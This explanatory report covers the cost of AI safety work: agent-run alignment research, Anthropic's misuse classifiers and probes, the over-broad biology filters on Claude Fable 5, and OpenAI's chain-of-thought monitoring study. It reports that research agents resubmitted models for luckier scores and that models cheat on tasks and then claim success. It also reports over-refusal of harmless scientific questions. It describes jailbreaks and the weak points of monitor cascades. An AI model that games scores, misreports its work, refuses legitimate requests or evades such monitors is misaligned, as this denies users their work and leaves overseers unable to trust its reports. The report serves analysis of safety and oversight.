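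For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip, and posted the result for the others to see. The rules barred them from using test questions or copying answers from a stronger model, and a monitor read their code before each run. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

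$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five tests. That mean is zero if any one test shows no improvement. The best methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, the methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

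#### The comparison with 28 researchers

The human baseline came from 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and an average of 2.5 years. Each had up to eight hours per idea, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Anthropic's chart for deception makes the difference look especially wide by comparing the agents' 85% with 20% for the people, which is the average of six human proposals. Anthropic writes that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, which would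 put the best human idea at roughly two-thirds of the gap.

#### What the search cost

Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour in inference, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the researchers. Five agents running for 48 hours would cost $960, excluding the chips for training. Anthropic's April study included training costs and came to about $22 an hour ($18,000 for 800 hours). At that rate, which is only a rough guide because the experiments differed, a full search would cost about $5,300 per failure. The human ideas cost up to $36,000, or about $5,100 for each of the seven failures. The agents may therefore save little or nothing per failure, but they produced some 150 methods that were already trained and scored, while the researchers produced four or so written proposals that someone else still had to implement.

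The cost rises with model size. When Chen and colleagues had agents address ten kinds of harm at once on open models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, they gave each of twelve agents eight Nvidia H100 chips for a week. That is about 16,000 chip-hours per model, or about $48,000 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour.

Inexpensive research can also produce methods that make a model worse for every user. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, but scores on a test of following exact instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The samples were so small that the check for damage could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring attempt closed far more of the safety gap than the best accepted one, with a combined score of 48 against 22, but it refused too many harmless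 requests.

#### Researcher time or computing time

In 2023, Leike argued for automating alignment research because "all you need to do is buy more GPUs", whereas hiring people doesn't scale nearly as well. The August study supports this for thinking up and trying out fixes to a known failure. Its agents did no better in 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea than in 30 runs that didn't, so computing time seems to replace researcher time for that part of the job.

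A test closer to a commercial product supports the same conclusion, with larger caveats. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and tried over 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that figure appears to compare the number of training examples, not money. Sonnet 5 was also optimizing for the same audit of ten failures that produced the score, while Anthropic's full training has to cover much more. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which any new model is likely to get.

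People still have to build the tests. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 questions and 25 answers by hand for each candidate test, and they expect to choose new tests as models outgrow the old ones. Using too few tests can produce methods that don't work on others. Agents that optimized one prompt-injection test closed 71% of its gap, but their method closed only 2% of the gap on a second test and made the model worse on a third. Anthropic similarly concluded from its April study that the bottleneck could move from thinking of ideas to evaluating them.

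More computing may add to the danger when a problem has no reliable test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that people supervise badly. On such tasks, even an AI that isn't trying to cheat could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a developer could release a model wrongly believing it was safe. Cheating was rare in the August study, where a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly for resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score. But those agents had numerical targets and short experiments. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days, and testing a fix for one could take many long runs.

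## Running costs: Anthropic's misuse classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Unlike one-time research, a misuse classifier costs its developer money on every request. Anthropic has published the costs of two versions of a classifier system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The January 2025 version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and the January 2026 version adds about 1%.

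### The 2025 system and its 23.7%

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added two classifiers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one to check the user's request and one to check the model's answer. Both were versions of a smaller language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and had a model generate training examples for each entry. For example, high-school chemistry was permitted and purifying restricted chemicals was forbidden. In automated tests with chemical-weapons questions, the guarded model blocked over 95% of attempts to get around its safety training, compared with 14% for the model alone.

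An earlier prototype had been impractical. Its classifiers were built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded, and refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. To reduce refusals, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of permitted subjects and reset the thresholds for blocking. Switching the classifiers to Haiku reduced the computing they needed.

The 23.7% is an estimate based on prices. Sharma and colleagues took 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai and counted their tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. The average input had N = 19,323 tokens and the average answer had M = 607. They then priced the work of both the classifiers and the guarded model using Anthropic's public price list. Leaving out the single token that the request classifier writes as its verdict, the calculation is

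$$\text{overhead} = \frac{h\,(N+M)}{s_{\text{in}}N + s_{\text{out}}M}$$

where h is Haiku's price for reading a token, and s_in and s_out are Sonnet's prices for reading and writing one. Since inputs were about 32 times as long as answers, the request classifier accounted for 97% of the classifiers' bill. On this estimate, nearly all of the overhead came from having a second, smaller model read everything the customer had sent.

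Prices include a profit margin, so the estimate matches the extra computing only if Anthropic's margins on the two models are similar. It also assumes that the answer classifier reads each finished answer once, but the real system checks answers as the model writes them.

A 23.7% overhead would have cost OpenAI about $950 million over four months, based on Sevilla and colleagues' estimate of what it spent running GPT-5.

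The classifiers also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 more refusals, so sampling error alone could move the figure by roughly 0.17 points in either direction.

### Reading the request and the answer together

The 2025 classifiers judged requests and answers separately, and testers found harmful exchanges in which neither half looked dangerous enough to block. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested a single "exchange classifier", which checks the answer in light of the request that prompted it. Testers found serious weaknesses in it about half as often per attempt, but it needed 50% more computation than the earlier system, mainly because a Haiku-sized model now checked the answers instead of a smaller one.

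That increase is hard to reconcile with the price-based estimate, in which reading answers made up only 3% of the bill. The 2026 comparison must include costs missing from the price list, probably from checking an answer repeatedly as the model writes it. If the two figures could simply be multiplied, the exchange classifier would have added about 36% to the cost of running the model.

### A cheap screening stage

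The next step was a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. A false alarm at this stage leads to a second check, not a refusal, so the screening classifier can be fairly crude and flag far more traffic than a developer would want to block.

Let c₁ be the cost of screening an exchange, c₂ the cost of the full classifier, and f the fraction of traffic passed on. The average cost per exchange is

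$$C = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built the full classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5 and screened all traffic with a model that cost about a third as much. About 10% of traffic went on to the full classifier. If running the full classifier on all traffic costs 1, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. Screening accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share the researchers report.

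The whole system was 5.4 times cheaper to run than the exchange classifier. By this arithmetic, the cascade accounts for a factor of about 2.3, and newer models and more efficient software account for the rest. The researchers credit the updated full classifier alone with a threefold saving. Multiplied by the cascade's 2.3, that would make the system almost 7 times cheaper rather than 5.4, so some of these figures must be loosely rounded or overlap.

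Under the formula, the cost would be 0.33 even if the screening model passed nothing on, so further large savings had to come from cheaper screening.

One weakness of a cascade is that the full classifier never checks anything the screening stage judges harmless. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that attackers might find the weaker screening model easier to fool. Anthropic set the screening threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of its known examples of misuse. Expert testers outside its bounty program still got past this version of the cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

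### Reusing the model's own computations

A language model already does a great deal of computing on every token. At each of its layers it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by a set of learned weights and adds them up to produce a score:

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top a_t + b)$$

Here a_t stands for the activations at token t, w and b are learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability that the exchange is harmful.

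During training, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not cause a whole conversation to be classified as harmful. They also gave the most weight to the highest-scoring tokens, because the training examples had only one label per exchange. Without this weighting, the probe would have been penalized for scoring the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless.

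Their estimate of the savings uses Google's open Gemma 3 models as an illustration. They take the 27-billion-parameter version to have 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. Each activation needs one multiplication and one addition:

$$2 \times 46 \times 4096 \approx 377{,}000 \text{ operations per token}$$

A separate classifier the size of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as a probe. The estimate is approximate, but the gap is so large that running a probe adds almost no computation.

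Probes looked promising in the earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. Their best simple probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. Retraining only the last layer of the guarded model did slightly better than a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size, at an illustrative overhead of about 4%. Anthropic would not publish its models' designs, so the researchers could not give the actual overhead. They also had not let testers attack the probes directly.

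The 2026 system uses a probe to screen all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final decision weights the probe's score at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. Combining the two works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

The table shows the researchers' comparison and the model each system guarded. They define a high-risk weakness as a method that gets answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight test questions.

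| System | Model guarded | Computing, relative to the older system | High-risk weaknesses per 1,000 test queries | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

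If the cascade's 27.8% corresponds to 0.43 of the full classifier's cost, running the full classifier on everything would cost about 64% as much as the older system. The probe is nearly free, so the cost formula predicts that the final system should cost 5.5% of that, or 3.5%, which matches the last figure in the computing column. The probe therefore saved money by removing the cost of the screening model and by sending on about half as much traffic.

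### What the comparison leaves uncertain

Multiplying 3.5% by the original 23.7% gives an overhead of about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The multiplication is only approximate because the older system in the table differs slightly from the one Sharma and colleagues measured. It protected a later model and used a smaller classifier for answers.

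The percentage also depends on the model being protected, because a filter with a fixed cost per request makes up a larger share of the total cost when the model is cheap to run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that classifiers against biological weapons come close to 5% of total inference costs for some of the company's models. He did not say which models or which classifier version he meant. He worried that rivals could lower their costs by removing such filters.

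The refusal rates are harder to compare than the computing costs. Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but when the researchers measured the older system again, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the drop about 32%. The 0.38% was also an increase over an unguarded model, measured per conversation, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged. A conversation can contain many queries, so a rate per query is usually lower.

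The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long shadow run, in which the classifiers scored real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without blocking anything. Anthropic calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the researchers counted every flagged query, some of which may have been harmful.

The final system also refused more than the two intermediate ones did, at 0.050% compared with 0.038% and 0.036%. The models and periods differ, so the probe may not be the cause, but the researchers also found that it flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did. Some of the savings on computing may therefore have come at the expense of scientists, who are among the customers most likely to ask about dangerous subjects. (False refusals became a much larger issue with the filters on Claude Fable 5.)

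The security figures are based on small counts. Testers found 13 high-risk weaknesses in the older system in 695,000 queries and one in the final system in 198,000, so a second discovery would have doubled the final system's rate. The evidence that the final system is cheaper to run is considerably stronger than the evidence that it is safer, although nothing suggests that it is less safe. Anthropic's researchers presented *Constitutional Classifiers++* at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, but outsiders cannot repeat the measurements on Anthropic's traffic.

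### Waiting time

A filter can also make customers wait. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that checking the request need not delay the answer, because a small classifier can run at the same time as the model's processing. A cascade delays only the small share of requests that go on to the second check.

Answers are harder to check because chatbots usually stream them, displaying words as the model produces them. If a developer checked each answer only after it was finished, the user would see nothing until then. At an assumed speed of 60 tokens a second, an average Claude.ai answer of 607 tokens would take about ten seconds to appear. This delay would recur with every answer, even if the classifier used no computing.

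Sharma and colleagues avoided the wait by having their classifier score the answer after every token. Each score predicts whether the whole answer will turn out to be harmful, and the system stops the answer when the score passes a threshold. But the user has already seen everything up to that point. In a test on 10,000 answers to attempted misuse, the system blocked 96.7%. The researchers then cut off the answers where the classifier would have stopped them and found that 117, or 1.17% of all the attempts, had already revealed harmful information.

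A separate classifier is always at least one step behind the model because it can't score a token until the model has written it. A probe can score the token while the model is generating it. In deployment, the 2026 system also replaces the 16-token average with a running average, which is easier to run for many users at once because it stores one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores.

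### Figures from Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind arrived at a similar design for a different danger, cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognize requests for help with such attacks. A probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check each request, which is broadly consistent with the Gemma estimate.

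The researchers compared the methods on an error score that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04% as a checker, and the probe they chose scored 2.64% (lower is better). Passing the 8% of cases where the probe was uncertain to Flash gave a lower error than either method alone. They also report a cascade that beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. That implies passing on only about 2% of traffic, because passing on 8% would cost about one-twelfth as much as checking everything with Flash if the probe costs almost nothing to run. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, and the probes did little to stop attackers who adapted to them.

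Including long documents raised the cost of training a probe by a factor of 22, because some contained about a million tokens and their activations would not fit in the memory of Google's chips. The researchers instead developed new designs that learned from short texts and still worked on long ones. One of these, found by an automated search, had an error of 2.53%, compared with 2.38% for a probe trained on long documents. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini, but they do not give that system's running cost.

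OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports, with little detail, that a tool for reasoning through the company's written safety policies has used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. If that total covers only running the product, the tool adds 16/84, or about 19%, to the rest of the compute. This is close to Anthropic's 23.7%, but it is a maximum and covers many more kinds of harm.

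OpenAI uses more safety computing and stricter policies when a product is new, then adjusts the policies as it learns how people use the product. If the extra computing also falls over time, it would be more like a one-time launch expense than a permanent overhead. OpenAI also uses small classifiers to decide which content needs a more compute-intensive check. In some cases it runs that check in the background while the user reads the answer. This avoids a delay, but the user may see unsafe content before the system intervenes.

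### When the research pays for itself

Anthropic has not said what the research behind the 2026 system cost. Suppose it was $50 million, an invented figure. The new system saves about 22.7% of the cost of running the model (23.7% minus 1%), so the research pays for itself once the developer has spent

$$\frac{\$50\text{ million}}{0.227} \approx \$220\text{ million}$$

on inference. OpenAI would have reached that point in about a week, going by the estimate of $1 billion a month for GPT-5. A company that spends $10 million a year on inference would need 22 years. Both calculations assume that the company would otherwise have used the 2025 classifiers. A developer that would have used no filter saves nothing and has a new cost of about 1%.

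Developers must repeat some of the work for each new model. A probe depends on the activations of one model, so a developer must train a new probe when it replaces that model, while a separate classifier can in principle guard the new model unchanged. Training a linear probe takes little compute, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that a quarter of their training data was enough. Testing the new system against determined attackers takes more resources. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues consider regular testing by people essential because automated tests alone can make a defense look stronger than it is.

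## False refusals: the filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's January 2026 classifiers flagged about one in 2,000 queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five months later it released Claude Fable 5 with filters that interrupted almost one session in twenty and blocked nearly every question about biology. Anthropic expected many of the blocked questions to be harmless but accepted this so that it could release the model sooner, a fairly clear case of a developer trading one form of safety cost for another.

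### The safety margin

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, for the public. Fable 5 came with classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the practice of training a rival model on another model's answers. When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers it instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

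No classifier separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly, so a stricter setting catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band of requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

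A short calculation shows why a developer might do this. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, B the cost of blocking a harmless request, and H the cost of answering a harmful one. Blocking costs less on average when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, or

$$p > \frac{B}{B+H}$$

If H were 10,000 times B (an invented ratio), the developer should block any request with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Nearly all requests close to that threshold would be harmless. A more capable model raises H, which lowers the threshold. A fallback also lowers it, because a user loses less by getting a weaker answer than by getting no answer.

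The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A user who finds a phrasing that gets slightly past the classifier will usually reach only the requests in the margin, which are very unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing in an outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that removes the safeguards altogether, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. These results cover the whole system, so they don't show how much the margin contributed.

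### How often the filters triggered at launch

In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. Press reports, including Claburn's *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (2026), took their "under 5% of sessions" from this statement, and it is the right figure for the launch. Some reports instead gave 0.05% of queries. That matches the share that the January classifiers flagged on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is probably where the number came from.

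The two figures also count different things, sessions and queries. A session is a whole conversation or piece of work, and it counts as affected if any query in it falls back. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of a fallback, a session would need about 100 queries to have a 5% chance of at least one. The rate per session is more informative for users, because after a fallback Anthropic's apps stay on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back.

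Anthropic described the 95% as early data, and it published the figure on launch day, so the sessions behind it may differ from those of the general public. It is also an average over everything people do with the model. If a fraction w of sessions concerns biology and the filters interrupt a fraction r_b of those and r_o of all others, the overall rate is

$$r = w\,r_b + (1-w)\,r_o$$

If 3% of sessions concern biology and all of them fall back, along with 1% of the rest, the overall fallback rate is just under 4%. Anthropic could then truthfully report that more than 95% of sessions were unaffected, even though no biologist could use the model for biology.

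#### What outside testers found

Independent tests found the same pattern. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The model's score on the overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which took it from second place to 94th. Someone who read only the overall index would have concluded that the filters had almost no effect on performance.

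The self-published *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which had no outside review, tested Fable 5 on much easier questions. It used 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects, and the filters blocked 43 of them.

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
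| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

The overall block rate of 36% is not very informative because it depends on how many subjects near biology the test included. The filters blocked 43 of 60 questions in the four biology, chemistry and medicine subjects and none in the other four. They blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but that finding rests on four questions and could well be chance. The test also covered only one setting of the classifiers at one time. Its main result is believable mostly because it agrees with Anthropic's account of blocking almost all biology. The filters blocked no computer security questions, which seems to conflict with the near-total refusals Vals AI reported, but the exam asked about concepts, while security benchmarks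 often ask a model to carry out an attack.

### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with one more restriction, on requests to help build leading AI models, such as designing the infrastructure for large training runs. Anthropic worried about speeding up rivals that might lack matching safeguards. Unlike the other filters, this one did not notify users. According to the original system card (the safety document that accompanies a model), quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would make it less effective, for example by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal activations.

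Anthropic estimated that the policy would affect about 0.03% of traffic, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. It drew strong objections despite that small share. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought it strengthened the argument that safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for AI research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher who writes Interconnects, found the visible biology and cybersecurity filters frustrating but consistent, and asked why Anthropic hadn't built a visible filter for AI research too.

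By June 10 Anthropic had reversed the policy and apologized. Its *System Card* (2026), as revised on June 11, describes a classifier that sends such requests to an Opus model, with a notice. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in a post on *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. Anthropic had chosen a hidden safeguard because it could be narrower, which allowed a quick release with very few false positives. The company called this choice "the wrong tradeoff".

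Secrecy did lower the number of false refusals, but anyone doing AI research with Fable 5 had to wonder whether a poor answer was the model's best, even if their requests never triggered the safeguard. With a visible fallback, the user can rephrase the question or take it to a competitor. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the notices but would have preferred the company to drop the restriction entirely.

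### The July return and the August update

Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended both models in response to a US export-control order, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. The company considered the technique a minor jailbreak that unlocked only routine defensive work.

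Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. The company says the classifier works in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It did not say how much more often. If Anthropic's tests are right, the security gain was small, because an attacker could have used a cheaper model for the same task. The classifier may have mattered more for getting the model back on sale, in which case Anthropic again accepted more false refusals to shorten a delay.

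Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filters on August 6 and announced the change the next day. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, then consulted experts, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Users should now be able to ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms or help with a biology course. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, because Anthropic withholds help with this professional work by policy.

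The 85% figure also indicates how wide the margin was at launch. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches dual-use and harmful requests. If that is true and its tests resemble ordinary use, at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were for questions Anthropic now considers safe to answer. The figure is Anthropic's own, and the announcement doesn't report how often the narrower filter misses harmful requests.

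"False positive" also has a narrower meaning here than "false refusal". If a vaccine researcher makes a harmless but dual-use request, they get the weaker model, and Anthropic counts that as the filter working correctly. The filter's false-positive rate could fall to zero and such researchers would still get the weaker model.

### Who pays for a blocked question

At launch, Anthropic absorbed much of the direct expense. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) sets out the rules for developers. If the classifier blocked a request before Fable 5 had written anything, the customer paid nothing for the input. Anthropic also discounted the second attempt, on Opus 4.8. Models normally store their processing of a long conversation so that rereading it is cheaper, and a customer who switches models has to pay for that processing again. Anthropic charged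 for the fallback as if Opus 4.8 had already stored the conversation.

The discount matters for long conversations. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of the Opus models, according to Interconnects. Processing and storing a 100,000-token conversation for the first time on Opus 4.8, which cost $5 per million input tokens, would normally cost 62.5 cents. Under the fallback rule it cost 5 cents. The customer still paid the Opus price for the answer.

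By September, Anthropic had moved some of the expense to customers. According to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company now charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block, even if Fable 5 has written nothing. Cybersecurity requests blocked before Fable 5 writes anything remain free. Anthropic says that free refusals make it cheap to attack the safeguards by sending many variations of a request, and that false positives are rarest in the categories it charges for. But a customer whose harmless question is blocked pays the same charge as an attacker. If Anthropic bills the input at Fable 5's ordinary price, a blocked question about a new 100,000-token document costs $1, and the Opus answer costs extra.

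When a classifier interrupts an answer partway through, the customer pays Fable 5's price for the input and the part already written, then pays separately for the rest, which Opus writes.

Companies that build on Fable 5 also have to add the fallback to their own code. It is automatic in Anthropic's apps, but requests through the programming interface are refused unless they include a fallback setting. Bricken and colleagues warn that developers have to include the setting everywhere a program sends a request, including retry buttons and secondary agents. Sending the same request to Fable 5 again doesn't help, because the blocked text is still in the conversation. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memories, so a document the user never wrote can trigger a block.

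#### The difference between the two models

How much a user loses when Opus answers depends on the question. A student who asks about natural selection probably loses very little, since Opus 4.8 could already handle such questions before Fable 5 existed. The loss is larger on long, difficult work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks that a computer can check, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, while Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of the same tasks. When the safeguards diverted Fable 5's work to Opus, the pass rate was 17.6%, though the diverted tasks may have differed in difficulty.

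Biologists may have lost the most per question. In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Although Anthropic was testing its own product, the result suggests that the filters kept biologists from using the better model where it offered a real advantage. A count of false refusals gives the student's question and the biologist's the same weight, even though the biologist may have lost more.

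All users of Fable 5 also accepted that Anthropic keeps every request and answer for 30 days, whether or not a filter stops the request. Anthropic does this partly to detect attacks and partly to find false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because it would have had to hand over its private questions.

### Refusals in exchange for delay

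Anthropic said it chose the wide margin to release Fable 5 sooner. It wrote in August that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". It had already doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before launch, but tuning a classifier takes repeated rounds of training and testing. Lambert estimates that Anthropic had also held the model for more than two months after training it, though he calls his estimate imperfect. The company therefore accepted some delay and used false refusals to avoid more.

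Launching before the narrower biology filter was ready gave the public roughly 40 days to use Fable 5 for everything the filters allowed. Anthropic released the narrower filter in the August update, 58 days after the launch, and the suspension took up about 19 of those days. If Anthropic had waited, the filter might well have taken longer than 58 days, since the company would have had no public traffic from which to learn where the filters were wrong.

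For most users, that was a good exchange. Even users whose questions the filters blocked were not much worse off than they would have been with a delay, because Anthropic's best public model during the wait would have been an Opus model anyway, first Opus 4.8 and later Opus 5. They lost mainly time and convenience, and sometimes money when a block came in the middle of an answer. Developers who hadn't set up the fallback lost more, since a refusal could stop an automated job.

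A false refusal is also easier to undo than a missed attack. Anthropic could correct the biology filter in August, but it could not have withdrawn help it had already given to someone making a weapon. Anthropic's capability tests suggested that Fable 5 could give such a person significant help unavailable elsewhere. On that evidence, a wide margin was reasonable for the launch.

Critics who accepted the need for filters mostly objected that they were imprecise. The software engineer Addy Osmani called the intention understandable but complained that the filters caught too many requests related to each dangerous subject. When he asked for a statistics calculator for clinical-trial data, they sent the request to Opus. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, described the safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic agreed that they were stricter than ideal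 and promised to narrow them, which the August update did for biology.

The remaining objection is that Anthropic chose the exchange and customers bore much of the loss. The company gained sales by releasing the model earlier, a little over a week after confidentially filing for a stock-market listing, while people in biology and security got less of the product. Anthropic withheld the model's full ability from biology and medicine, where it sees the greatest opportunity for AI to do good. A delay would have cost Anthropic more and spread the loss over all its customers.

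Anthropic's later Claude Opus 5 has no such biology fallback, because the company judged it less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks. Opus 5.5 is more capable, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* reports that it has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's, which send dual-use requests to Opus 5. As cheaper models gain the same abilities, the filters will affect customers who never paid for Fable 5.

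## Paying for readable reasoning: OpenAI's monitoring study

Misuse filters guard against users with bad intentions, but a model can also misbehave unprompted, for example by cheating on a programming task and then reporting success. Some models write a chain of thought before answering, which is intermediate text in which they work through the problem. A second model can read that text for signs of misbehavior, giving the developer a chance to notice it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the chain of thought works far better than checking only a model's actions and final answers. For instance, the result of a failed experiment may not show whether the model tried.

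A developer that relies on readable reasoning has to run a monitor to read it. The developer may also have to let the model write more reasoning than it needs, and give up training methods or designs that would make the reasoning less revealing. The monitor and the extra reasoning are recurring costs, while giving up methods or designs limits what the model can do.

### How OpenAI scores monitorability

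OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behavior, such as whether the model relied on a hint. Its researchers built 13 evaluations of three types, covering 24 environments. In an intervention test, they change something about the task and check whether the monitor can find the reason for the model's changed behavior in the model's reasoning. In a process test, the model solves a problem with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of a handful of theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict a fact that the researchers can verify, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

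The score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which uses the same measure, gives it as

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

TPR is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and TNR is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing. One that flags at random scores at most 0.25.

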